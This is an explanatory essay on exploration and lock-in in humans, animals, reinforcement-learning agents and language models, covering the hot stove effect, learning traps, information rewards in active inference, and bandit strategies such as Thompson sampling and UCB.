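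Suppose a safe option always pays 1, while a risky one pays 0 or 3 with equal probability, averaging 1.5. A learner starts with the correct estimate of 1.5 and always picks the option with the higher estimate. After each try, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the latest payoff. If it moves halfway, a single 0 at the start lowers the estimate to 0.75, which is less than the safe option pays, so it never tries the risky option again. If it moves only a fifth of the way, the first 0 lowers the estimate to 1.2 and a second lowers it to 0.96. The fast learner therefore has a 50% chance of abandoning the risky option within two tries, and the slow learner has a 25% chance. Both are certain to abandon it eventually, because a long enough run of zeros is bound to occur.

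Denrell and March showed that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or based on a less reliable memory, but such learners also stay longer with options that really are poor. In Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias appears even if the learner samples a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it completely.

In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier simulated a learner of this kind that sometimes chose at random. It became risk-averse when it learned quickly or rarely departed from the option that looked best. They then tested 185 people choosing alone and 400 choosing in groups of two to eight. Learning from others improved people's decisions, even when most of them were biased towards the safe option.

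Other experiments limit how much the hot stove effect explains. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert ran two experiments in which the state of the options changed over time. People repeated a risky choice more often after a win than after a loss, but the typical participant did not become risk-averse. This fits the earlier point that an agent has reason to recheck an option if it thinks the world may have changed.

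*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared people who saw only the payoff they received (partial feedback) with people who also saw what the other option would have paid (full feedback). After a change, people with partial feedback chose the better option 44% of the time if the change was an improvement and 67% if it was a deterioration. With full feedback, the figures were 52% and 64%. Missing feedback therefore seems to account for about half of the gap, and something else makes people slow to notice improvements.

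People can explore too much as well as too little. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev found that people's willingness to try new options depended heavily on the most frequent result of doing so. If new options lost 1 point nine times out of ten and won 20 points otherwise, they would gain 1.1 points on average, but someone guided by the usual result would avoid them. A risk-only agent would go by the average, so this kind of under-exploration has a different cause from the agent's.

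### Learning traps

A learning trap is a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, studied a trap that arises when people attend to only one feature of an object when two matter. People reliably fell into it across a series of experiments, even when the researchers changed the task in ways that should have helped.

Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, adapted the task for children and first tested it on 42 adults. Participants saw blocks with spots or stripes, in black or white. Some blocks were "zaffs", which activated a machine and earned a reward, while trying any other block led to a loss. Participants who avoided a block neither gained nor lost anything, and did not find out whether it was a zaff.

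In one version, every block was a zaff except those with white stripes. A person who loses on a white-striped block may conclude that all stripes are bad. From then on, they choose only spotted blocks and get a reward every time, so they never see evidence against their rule or discover that black-striped blocks are zaffs too. If the four kinds are equally common, they miss a third of the available rewards.

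The adults did fall into the trap. Other studies have also reproduced the original finding. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a successful repeat of Rich and Gureckis's first experiment by Ostrowski and colleagues in 2023. *The role of attentional processes* reports two eye-tracking experiments with 324 participants in total, and in the first, many people again used a one-feature rule and missed rewards.

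A short-sighted risk-only agent would behave much the same way if it made the same generalisation. A link between options can help a greedy agent learn about one option from another, but here the supposed link carries a mistake about one kind of block over to the next.

Children aged four to seven explored more than adults and learned the true rule better. Liquin and Gopnik asked whether children draw different conclusions from a bad result or are more willing to risk another. Children and adults both predicted that a block similar to one that had given a bad result would give one too, but the children were more likely to try it anyway. When the researchers gave each group the kind of evidence the other usually collects, each group learned like the other.

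An agent that minimised only the expected loss of its next choice would not try a block that it expected to lead to a loss. The children must therefore have wanted the information, cared little about the loss or expected the knowledge to be useful later. They did use what they learned to earn more rewards, although less efficiently than adults. Liquin and Gopnik also cite research in which people began only in later adolescence to explore strategically, when the information would help with later decisions. Careful planning is therefore a less likely explanation for the four-year-olds' choices.

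### Do people explore more when they have more choices left?

In 2014, Robert Wilson and colleagues published the horizon task, which varies how useful information will be. Participants choose between two slot machines with unknown average payoffs. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, payoffs vary around each average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the experimenter dictates the first four plays. In some games, participants play one machine once and the other three times during those four plays, and in others they play each machine twice. They then have either one free choice or six.

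In games with only one choice left, the player can't use anything they learn from it. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that these games serve as a baseline, to account for some people liking uncertain options and others disliking them. Researchers measure directed exploration by how much more often people choose the less familiar machine when they have six choices instead of one. They measure random exploration by how much more often people choose the machine with the lower average when they have six choices instead of one, in games where they have seen both machines equally often (*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* sets out both measures).

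A player who cares only about points, but plans ahead, should show directed exploration. Suppose the player knew nothing about the two machines beforehand and has seen one once and the other three times, with the same average so far. If the player is free to switch afterwards, one more play on the machine seen once is worth about 2.3 points on each later choice, compared with only 0.9 for the machine seen three times. Starting with the less familiar machine is better by nearly 7 points in total when six choices are left, but the two machines are equally good when only one is left.

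Wilson and colleagues found that both directed and random exploration increased when people had more choices left. Planning predicts the increase in directed exploration without requiring a separate desire for information. Someone who added a fixed bonus for information would prefer the less familiar machine just as strongly with one choice left as with several. The measure subtracts the preference people show with one choice left, which removes any constant curiosity and leaves only the part that depends on future choices.

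The increase in random exploration is harder to explain. When both machines are equally familiar, neither a perfect planner nor an agent with an information bonus has a reason to choose the one with the lower average. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* points out that perfect planning is too hard to compute in most cases and that well-tuned random choice can perform almost as well. People may therefore use randomness as a substitute that takes less computation.

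The two kinds of exploration also seem to have different sources. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* found that magnetic stimulation of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. By contrast, *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* found less random exploration in older adults.

### Simulated rats with different motives

*Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated rat that chose 32 times between a safe arm and a risky arm. The safe arm always gave a small reward (utility 2). The risky arm gave either a large reward (utility 4) or nothing (utility −2). The rat initially assumed that these two results were equally likely, so it expected an average utility of 1 from the risky arm. In one set of simulations, the risky arm actually gave the large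 reward 75% of the time, so its true average utility was 2.5.

A rat with an information term mostly chose the risky arm at first, learned that it was better and stayed with it. When the risky arm paid out only 50% of the time, the rat went back to the safe arm after about ten trials. When the researchers removed the information term and made the rat's choices almost deterministic, it stayed with the safe arm and never learned that the risky arm was better. A rat without the term whose choices were very random eventually learned this, but developed only a weak preference for the risky arm.

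The information term in this simulation seems too strong, as on Friston and colleagues' grid, because the exact information gain from one visit is at most 0.69 nats, which couldn't outweigh the risky arm's initial disadvantage of 1.

A rat that planned ahead would also try the risky arm, even without an information term. Under the simulation's learning rule, one success would raise the estimated payout rate to 75%, and the risky arm would then be better by 0.5 on every later trial. The first try lowers expected reward by 1 and has a 50% chance of success, so it is worthwhile with more than five trials left. The curious rat and the planning rat would both try the risky arm early and settle on whichever arm seemed better, so an observer could tell them apart only by changing something else, such as the number of trials. Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that their model predicts no effect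 of the number of remaining choices, contrary to the results with people.

They also compared three ways to explore, with 100 simulated experiments for each. One rat sought information about how often the risky arm paid out, which is a parameter of its model. Another sought information about the current hidden state, and the third explored only at random. The risky arm paid out either 85% or 15% of the time.

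| Task | Which rats did well |
|---|---|
| Fixed payout rate, no cue | The parameter-seeking rat, if the rate was high |
| Payout rate changes at random, a cue reveals it | The state-seeking rat |
| Fixed payout rate, a cue reveals it | Both information-seeking rats |

In the first task, the state-seeking rat always chose the safe arm. There was no hidden state to discover, and it avoided the risky arm because the outcomes were ambiguous. An agent that seeks information can therefore still get stuck if it seeks the wrong kind.

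### Paying for information that has no use

The best evidence for a separate desire for information comes from choices in which the information can't help. Schwartenbeck and colleagues review experiments in which an animal chooses between two options and then waits for its reward. With one option, a signal during the wait reveals what the reward will be. The signal doesn't bring the reward sooner, and by then the animal can't change its choice.

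Pigeons prefer an option that yields two pellets on average to one that always yields three, if the first also gives them an informative signal. They give up a third of their food for information they can't act on. Starlings accept a lower chance of reward for an informative signal, and researchers have found similar preferences in rats, monkeys and humans. Planning can't explain this if only the food counts, because a signal that the animal can't act on has zero value to a planner.

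Another possible explanation is that animals enjoy looking forward to a reward. The signal would then be part of what they want, and expected utility could include it like any other pleasure. These experiments show that animals value something besides the food, but not whether they value the reduction in uncertainty itself.

In one experiment, monkeys preferred the informative option more strongly when more water was at stake. A model that adds a fixed value for information to the value of the reward doesn't explain this, because the preference should then be the same whatever the stakes. Schwartenbeck and colleagues reproduced the monkeys' choices by making the simulated agent less random as the stakes rose, with a fourfold change from the smallest stakes to the largest. This adjustment is plausible, but because it was made to fit a known result, the fit gives the model little support.

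### Agents trained on reward alone

Artificial agents can learn to explore without being rewarded for exploring. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to predict the value of each action in two simple games. The agent always took the action with the highest predicted value. The games were a bandit with three arms and a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes.

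Rentschler and Roberts proposed that exploration would emerge if the same environment recurred, the agent remembered earlier episodes, and training credited an action for rewards in later episodes. With all three conditions in place, the agent played each environment for 30 episodes on average, and its memory held 1,024 tokens, the units in which the model reads its history. They then removed one condition at a time. In the table, 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score of one that knows the best actions from the start.

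| Version | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Environment changes after one episode on average | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | Not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | No appreciable loss | 0.41 |

In the bandit, the full version also scored higher than an ε-greedy agent (0.50) and Thompson sampling (0.61). Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each arm from the agent's beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw, so it tries uncertain arms more often.

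The result without credit for later episodes was surprising because that agent was trained only on reward from the current episode. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's predictions vary with irrelevant details of its history, so its choices vary too, much as they would under Thompson sampling. They found that the agent's choices varied a lot at first and became more consistent with experience, which supports this explanation. But they had filled its memory with different random episodes before each run, and a network that merely reacted to those differences could produce the same pattern. If their explanation is right, the agent explores because of useful noise in its predictions, which is consistent with the rule that a short-sighted agent has no reason to seek information.

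The other two ablations are weaker evidence than they look, because Rentschler and Roberts mostly infer exploration from the agent's score. If the environment changes after every episode, or the agent forgets what it has learned, even an agent that explores a lot will score badly, because the information it gathers is of little use. Low scores in these versions therefore don't show that the agent stopped exploring. On the grid, the researchers also recorded where the agent went. It typically visited more of the grid before it concentrated on paths to the goal, but in some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found a path to it early by chance and then stopped exploring.

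The agent also didn't have to explore during training. Its training data came from random actions, so it saw what happened when other actions paid off, regardless of what it would have chosen.

### A small penalty that stops learning

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, but the path stayed the same, so an agent could find it by trial and error if it remembered its mistakes. They trained five networks with different kinds of memory and one without, each ten times for 20 million steps.

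When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, the networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes. The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. An agent that knew the path would never incur the penalty, so the best policy stayed the same. Yet the success rate of all six networks fell to zero. For most of the training, the typical episode contained no steps off the path and lasted the maximum 128 moves. The agents still moved at random, but only among squares they had found to be safe.

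These agents resembled the rat on its safe square, except that they had something to gain by leaving. Even a success on the last move would have been worth more than 60 penalties after discounting. The training objective gave enough weight to later rewards to make exploration worthwhile, but the agents had too little experience of success to learn this. Random movement freed the randomly trained agents in the bacterial simulation, but it didn't free these agents because they had learned to confine it to safe squares.

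With either of two novelty bonuses, the five networks with memory stopped being stuck and succeeded in 13% to 59% of episodes. One bonus was 2.6 times as large as the penalty and the other 0.3 times as large, but the best network recovered equally well with both, so the bonus didn't have to outweigh the penalty. The success rate of the network without memory stayed at or near zero, since it could visit new squares but couldn't remember the path.

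The penalty had no such effect in a second environment, where every move brought a loss and the agent had no safe area to stay in. Its harm in the first environment thus depended on the agent having a place where it could avoid losses forever.

### Language models

Language models often settle on an option too early, but for more than one reason. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on 64 bandits with ten arms each. In 50 turns, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger ones 65%, with hardly any new arms after the first ten turns. The smallest model tended to repeat the most common action in its history even if the reward was low, which isn't a way to minimise expected loss. The largest mostly avoided this but favoured the best arm it had tried so far. When asked to use the exploration rule UCB, it correctly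 identified which arm to choose 87% of the time. Even in those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and the best arm it had already tried 58% of the time. Training the smallest model on reward increased the share of arms it tried by 12 percentage points.

Newer models have similar difficulties. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined 13,484 reasoning traces, the text that models produce before they choose, from 1,350 simulated research campaigns. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of the traces, but they chose less uncertain options than every predictive statistical policy in the comparison did. The paper states at one point that the models reliably act on their intention to explore, but it finds no correlation between that intention and the novelty or rarity of their choices. Prior knowledge can also discourage exploration.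 In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that models explored less when the names of the options suggested which was best. This improved performance when the names were accurate and severely harmed it when they were misleading.

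## Does rewarding information solve the problem?

The obvious remedy for an agent that gives no weight to information is to reward it for gaining it. Many of the simulated agents described so far explored once researchers added such a reward. But the reward can be too weak to change the agent's choice, or so strong that the agent neglects its task.

### When the sign has a cost

When Friston and colleagues attached a small loss of 1 to the sign, the rat that valued information but looked only one move ahead stayed in the centre. It avoided every shock, but it got no food and learned nothing.

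This rat scores each place by its expected loss minus its information gain and prefers the lowest score. The sign has an expected loss of 1 and an information gain of 0.495 nats, so it scores 0.505, while the centre scores 0. A more reliable sign wouldn't have changed the choice, because even a perfect one would score 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The published losses explain why the rat preferred the centre to the sign, but they still don't explain why it avoided the arms.

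Planning two moves ahead solves the problem, and a rat that did so would go to the sign even without a reward for information.

Another option is to multiply the information gain by a weight. With a weight above 2.02, the one-move rat would go to the sign, but it still wouldn't plan how to use what the sign shows. It would also accept a loss of 1 to read the sign that reveals only the colour of the food. With a weight of 5, it would accept a loss of 2 to read a sign, even though reading and following that sign has an expected loss of 0.2, which is worse than staying in the centre.

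### What made the rat on the grid explore?

The rat that explored nearly the whole grid was rewarded using the approximation described earlier, which greatly overstates what the rat can learn from an unvisited square. Its behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that an information reward prevents lock-in.

For two outcomes, the approximation averages 1/(2*a*₀), where *a*₀ is the square's total tally. It is accurate when the tallies are large. With ten safe outcomes and ten shocks, for example, it gives 0.025 nats, and the exact value is 0.024. But the rat starts with a total of 1/32 for each square, and the approximation is far too high for a total that small.

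Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, give the exact information gain as

$$\sum_i p_i\big[\psi(a_i+1)-\ln a_i\big]-\big[\psi(a_0+1)-\ln a_0\big]$$

where *aᵢ* is the tally for outcome *i*, *pᵢ* is *aᵢ*/*a*₀ and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Friston and colleagues did not run the simulation with this formula, but we can apply it to their tallies and losses.

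| Square | Expected loss | Approximate gain | Exact gain | Score with approximate gain | Score with exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never visited | 0 | 16 | 0.67 | −16 | −0.67 |
| Safe on its only visit | −0.97 | 0.48 | 0.05 | −1.45 | −1.02 |

The unvisited square has by far the lower score with the approximate gain, but with the exact gain the safe square scores lower, so the rat would stay there.

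The starting tallies also matter. If each one is *c*, the approximate scores are

$$\text{never visited: } -\frac{1}{4c}\qquad\text{safe on its only visit: } -\frac{1.5}{1+2c}$$

The two are equal when *c* is 1/4. With any larger starting tally, even the rat with the approximate reward would stay on its first safe square. A rat with tallies of 1/64 and the exact gain would leave only if the information were weighted by about 1.6 or more.

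### How much weight is enough?

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, worked out a weight that guarantees learning. Their agent repeatedly chooses a query, such as an experiment or a place to measure. It takes the query *x* with the highest value of

$$\beta\,I(x)-\mathbb{E}[h(x)]$$

where *I(x)* is the query's information gain and β is the weight, which they call curiosity. The term *h* is the agent's estimate of how far the result will fall short of the best one, and it is never negative. Their condition for sufficient curiosity is

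$$\beta\ge\min_x\frac{\mathbb{E}[h(x)]}{I(x)}$$

At least one query must have weighted information at least as large as its expected loss, and therefore a value of at least zero. The agent chooses the query with the highest value, so its choice also has a value of at least zero, even if it is a different query.

This limits how much the agent can lose while learning. Each unit of expected loss must come with at least 1/β nats of information, and the agent can't gain more information in total than the entropy of its starting belief, *H*₀. Its total expected loss is therefore at most β*H*₀. With four equally likely hypotheses, *H*₀ is 1.39 nats, so if the weight β is 6, the limit is 8.3.

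Li and colleagues use this to show that the agent's belief converges on the truth. The expected probability that the agent gives to false hypotheses falls to ε after at most

$$T=\frac{\beta H_0}{A\,\varepsilon}$$

queries, if β stays constant. Here *A* measures how well the chosen queries separate the hypotheses. On average, the false hypotheses must predict at least *A* more loss than the true one. With the same four hypotheses, a weight of 6 and *A* = 0.5, the agent needs at most 333 queries to reduce the probability of the false ones to 5%.

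The proof bounds the average of this probability over all the queries, which alone shows only that the probability gets this low at some point. But more evidence never lowers the expected probability that a Bayesian agent assigns to the truth, so the bound also holds at the end.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a safe query has an expected loss of 1 and no information gain, while an informative query has an expected loss of 3 and an information gain of 0.5 nats.

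| Weight | Value of the safe query | Value of the informative query | Choice | Sufficient curiosity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −2 | Safe | No |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | Tie | No |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | Informative | No |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | Informative | Yes |

The agent switches to the informative query once the weight exceeds 4, but the condition requires a weight of 6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may be conservative.

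A more serious limitation appears if we reduce both losses by 1, so that the safe query has a loss of 0 and the informative one a loss of 2. The agent makes the same choices as before, picking the safe query whenever the weight is below 4. But the safe query now has zero value at every weight, which is all that the proof requires of the chosen query. The theorem excludes this case only through *A*. All hypotheses predict the same loss for a query that teaches nothing, so *A* is zero and the limit on the number of queries becomes infinite.

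The rat on its safe square is in this situation, because it can stay there without risk but has nothing to learn by doing so. The theorem assumes that the agent's queries already distinguish between the hypotheses, so it does not show that curiosity would make such an agent leave.

### A guarantee for finding the best option

Li and colleagues also prove a result for an agent that is looking for the best point of an unknown smooth function, such as the most productive settings for a machine. The agent represents the function by a Gaussian process, a model in which nearby points tend to have similar values. If its curiosity is sufficient, its regret after *T* queries is, with high probability, at most

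$$\beta\rho_T+L\Big(\sqrt{\zeta_T}+\sqrt{2/\pi}\Big)\sqrt{C\,T\rho_T}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}B_t$$

where β is the largest weight used so far and ρ*ₜ* at *t* = *T* is the most information that *T* measurements could provide. *L* limits how quickly regret changes with the result, *C* depends on the noise in the measurements and ζ*ₜ* on how confident we want to be in the bound. *Bₜ* limits the error in the agent's own estimate of regret at query *t*.

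The average regret per query approaches zero if each of the three parts grows more slowly than *T*, even if total regret keeps growing. The agent needs a good estimate of its goal because, if *Bₜ* stays at 0.1, the last part adds 0.1 to the bound for every query, however curious the agent is.

The first part can also be a problem, because each query tends to provide less information as the agent learns, so the weight that the condition requires may rise. If that weight rises in proportion to *T*, the bound no longer shows that average regret falls.

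Li and colleagues tested the effects of giving curiosity too little or too much weight. In a small simulated world with a few hypotheses, they compared weights of 0.05, 0.8 and 2, and found that an agent with too little curiosity didn't reliably learn the truth. When the agent searched for the best point of a one-dimensional function with weights from 0.3 to 6, large weights led to more regret because it made measurements it didn't need.

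They also simulated sensors tracking a chemical plume, where readings above a certain level were useless. The agent had to find the source, estimate the wind or work out which of several sources were active. With each successive task, the readings revealed less about the answer and the agent needed a larger weight, but beyond some point increasing the weight made its estimates worse. They ran each test only five times, so the results support the general pattern better than any particular weight.

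### Why a fixed weight can still fail

After *N* tries of an option, the typical error in its estimated value shrinks as 1/√*N*, but the information gain from the next try shrinks faster, as 1/*N*. The option's value can therefore still be uncertain when one more try would add very little information. Kandemir and Çelikok trace the weakness of information rewards to this difference.

For an arm that pays out half the time, the typical error is 0.5/√*N* and the information gain is about 1/(2*N*). The last column of the table gives the weight at which the information reward equals the typical error.

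| Tries so far | Typical error | Information gain of the next try (nats) | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | 1,000 |

Suppose an agent with a weight of 1 compares this arm with a safe arm that it knows succeeds 47% of the time. After 100 tries of this arm, it has had slightly bad luck and seen 45 successes. The information reward raises the arm's score only from 0.45 to 0.455, so the agent switches to the safe arm. It never returns, because neither the estimate nor the information reward changes while it stays away.

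A weight of 10 would raise the score to 0.50 and keep the agent trying. But that agent can still stop later if the safe arm pays out 49.7% of the time. After 10,000 tries and similar bad luck, its estimate is 0.495 and the reward adds only 0.0005, for a score of 0.4955.

Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this problem affects every fixed weight on information. They consider agents that face the same short task many times, know the rewards and learn from experience where their actions lead. For each weight, they construct a task with four states, two actions and two moves in which, with a probability of at least 1 in 24, the agent takes the best action only a limited number of times and then never again. A larger weight raises the limit, roughly in proportion to the square of the weight, but doesn't remove it.

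If the agent's prior isn't very optimistic, the weight it gives to information has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of episodes to avoid lock-in. In practice, Li and colleagues instead recommend starting with a large weight and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. This avoids unnecessary exploration when the agent is right, but makes lock-in more likely when it has had bad luck.

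An agent that gives up in this way may not be making a mistake by its own standards. Kandemir and Çelikok point out that J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proposed a reward that also shrinks as 1/*N*, and showed in 2009 that an agent using it does nearly as well as the best Bayesian plan. That plan can also abandon a good option, as Rothschild's seller does. The lower bound is about worst-case regret, and an agent may consider the worst case unlikely enough to ignore.

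### Taking the square root

Kandemir and Çelikok correct the reward by using the square root of the information gain. The correction relies on Pinsker's inequality, which converts nats into units of value. If two beliefs differ by *D* nats of KL divergence, the averages that they give for any quantity with a range of *R* differ by at most

$$R\sqrt{D/2}$$

The arm's reward is either 0 or 1, so *R* is 1. After 100 tries, *D* is about 0.005 and the formula gives 0.05, the same as the typical error. After 10,000 tries, the formula's result and the typical error are both 0.005. The square root therefore shrinks at the same rate as the error.

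The main part of their corrected reward is

$$2R\sqrt{\ell\times\text{information gain}}$$

where *R* is the range of the values that could follow the action and ℓ is a factor that grows slowly, like a logarithm, and keeps the chance of an error small. Even with ℓ = 1, the reward after 100 tries is 0.14. This raises the unlucky arm's score from 0.45 to 0.59, and the agent tries it again.

With this correction, the agent's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of moves, so the regret per move approaches zero. Kandemir and Çelikok also show that other powers do worse. If the power is above one half, the reward fades too quickly and the agent can permanently stop trying a better action. If it is below one half, the reward fades too slowly, and in some tasks the agent keeps testing an inferior action for too long. With the fourth root, for example, regret can grow as the 3/4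 power of the number of episodes.

When the goal stays the same, the best guarantee that Kandemir and Çelikok prove for the corrected information reward is weaker than the one for a bonus based on visit counts. The difference depends on how many places an action can lead to, because the corrected reward covers uncertainty about every possible result, including results that have little effect on the goal.

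### When goals change

Covering every result is useful if someone chooses the agent's next goal after looking at what it has learned. Suppose a rat has made 100 independent estimates, each with a 1% chance of being badly wrong. If an experimenter chooses one in advance, it is probably fine. But there is a 63% chance that at least one is badly wrong, and an experimenter who knows the maze could base the next goal on that one.

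Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this kind of choice can make regret grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes for Bayes-UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus only for uncertainty about its current goal. The corrected information reward doesn't depend on the goal, so it protects the agent whatever the goal is. Sets of plausible transition probabilities, which an agent can build from visit counts, give the same protection.

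This protection increases regret. In a class of difficult problems with *S* states, the best possible agent has about *S*^(1/4) times as much regret as it would with a fixed goal. For agents that don't treat earlier goals as evidence about the world, such as active inference agents, the factor is about √*S*. With 10,000 states, these factors are about 10 and 100, ignoring logarithmic factors.

These results give some support to the argument that agents should learn more than their present task requires, but only for goals chosen using the agent's own data, which could include goals the agent sets itself. If a changing series of goals is fixed before the agent starts, an ordinary algorithm based on visit counts handles it with no extra regret in these problems.

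### An information seeker that stays near its food

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulated an agent that minimised expected free energy and planned far ahead, taking its future beliefs into account. It lived on a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and the agent had to stand on a source to tell whether it was full. Each move used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and the agent could store at most 30. Its only preference was to avoid running out of energy.

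When the agent almost always took the action with the lowest expected free energy, it settled near one food source. As Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made its choices less random, it survived longer but moved around less. The entropy of its location fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, equivalent to going from about 15 equally visited squares to two.

They compared the active inference agent with one designed to keep as many future actions open as possible. The second agent also avoids running out of energy, because it would then have no choices left. At a setting where the two survived for similar lengths of time, the second agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per 1,000 moves and the active inference agent 3.8 times.

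Part of the reason is that the version of expected free energy in this experiment penalises ambiguity at every step. When the agent is away from a food source, its reading about that source is no better than a coin flip, which adds 0.69 nats to the penalty. The penalty is therefore 0.69 nats at either source and 1.39 nats away from both. A trip between the corners takes eight moves, seven of which end on squares with the higher penalty. This gives the agent a reason to stay where its readings are clearer, even when it has little left to learn there.

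Staying near one source also kept the agent alive longer, so it was a sensible strategy given its preferences. But the result shows that long plans and a term for uncertainty don't guarantee wide exploration.

### When information becomes a distraction

An information reward can also keep an agent busy with things that don't matter. Researchers call one form of this the noisy-television problem. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict will keep getting that reward for as long as it watches random static on a screen.

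Expected free energy is supposed to avoid this by giving no value to noise, but whether it does depends on what the model treats as a hidden state. In the earlier comparison of three places, the coin flip scored no better than the blank wall. If the model includes the side on which the coin has landed as a hidden state, seeing the coin provides 0.69 nats of information, and the coin flip scores as well as the sign that points to the food. Someone flips the coin again before each visit, so the agent can gain the same amount of information every time.

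Kandemir and Çelikok prove that an active inference agent can fall into this trap even if it already knows all the rewards and the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Suppose one action takes the agent to one of eight rooms at random, and it sees which room it is in when it arrives. This resolves ln 8 = 2.08 nats of uncertainty. With a weight of 1, the agent would give up as much as 2 units of reward to take this action, and would do so every time. It learns nothing that could improve a later choice, because it only resolves uncertainty that its own action has just created.

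A reward for learning how the world works is safer, because each observation leaves less to learn. If an agent initially considers every bias of the coin equally likely, the first flip provides 0.19 nats of information about the bias. After 100 flips, the next flip provides only about 0.005 nats.

An agent rewarded for information may still spend its time learning irrelevant facts. Kandemir and Çelikok describe an agent that already knows enough to choose the best action but is still learning how often different observations occur. If a worse action produces a large variety of observations, the agent prefers it when the weight on information is high enough. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes until it has seen most of the possible observations. If there are more than twice as many possible observations as episodes, the episodes run out first.

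### Other ways to break lock-in

Random exploration, optimism and Thompson sampling also prevent an agent from giving up on an option for good, and none of them requires a reward for information. Information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy developed, does use information, but only about which action is best. It chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimise

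$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{information gain about which action is best}}$$

The table compares the methods on the earlier bandit, which has an unknown arm and a safe arm that pays out 45% of the time. It shows how likely each method is to try the unknown arm again straight after one failure. The last column shows roughly how many times each method would pull that arm over 1,000 turns if the arm never paid out.

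| Method | Chance of trying again next turn | Pulls of a worthless arm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss only | 0% | 1 |
| Random choice on 10% of turns | 5% | 50 |
| Optimism (UCB1) | 100% | 70 |
| Thompson sampling | 30% | 10 |
| Information-directed sampling | 48% | 7 or 8 |

Random exploration is the simplest method, but the losses it causes don't shrink as the agent learns. If the unknown arm turns out to pay 80%, the agent still uses the safe arm on 5% of turns and loses 0.35 of a payout on average each time. Active inference agents that choose actions at random, favouring better ones, have the same weakness. Kandemir and Çelikok show that these agents' regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes if the amount of randomness is fixed. Reducing the randomness over time can help, but only at a suitable rate.

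An optimistic agent's bonus for uncertainty shrinks only as fast as the typical error, so an unlucky start can't make it abandon a good option permanently. However, the agent also spends many turns confirming that bad options are bad. UCB1 keeps trying them for an especially long time, and methods that make better use of the agent's beliefs need fewer turns.

Thompson sampling tries the arm with a probability equal to the agent's credence that it is the better one. As failures accumulate, it therefore cuts back on wasted pulls much sooner, but the probability of another try never reaches zero.

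These advantages don't carry over to the three-armed maze. A Thompson sampler draws a location for the food from its beliefs and acts as if that location were correct, so it skips the sign, walks straight into an arm and gets a shock half the time. An optimistic agent also skips the sign if it assumes that the food will be in whichever arm it chooses. Both have an expected loss of 0, compared with −1.8 for reading the sign and following it. They try actions that might be the best, and going to the sign is never the best action once the location of the food is known.

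Information-directed sampling gives the agent a reason to read the sign, because the message helps it identify the better arm. The agent also ignores the colour of the food and the random static on the screen. But it has to calculate how each observation would change its belief about which action is best, which is difficult when there are many actions or long plans.

All these methods rely on the agent being able to recover from a bad result. Suppose each pull of the worthless arm had a 1% chance of ending the game. Over 1,000 turns, the game would end this way about 10% of the time with Thompson sampling, about 40% with random exploration and about half the time with UCB1.
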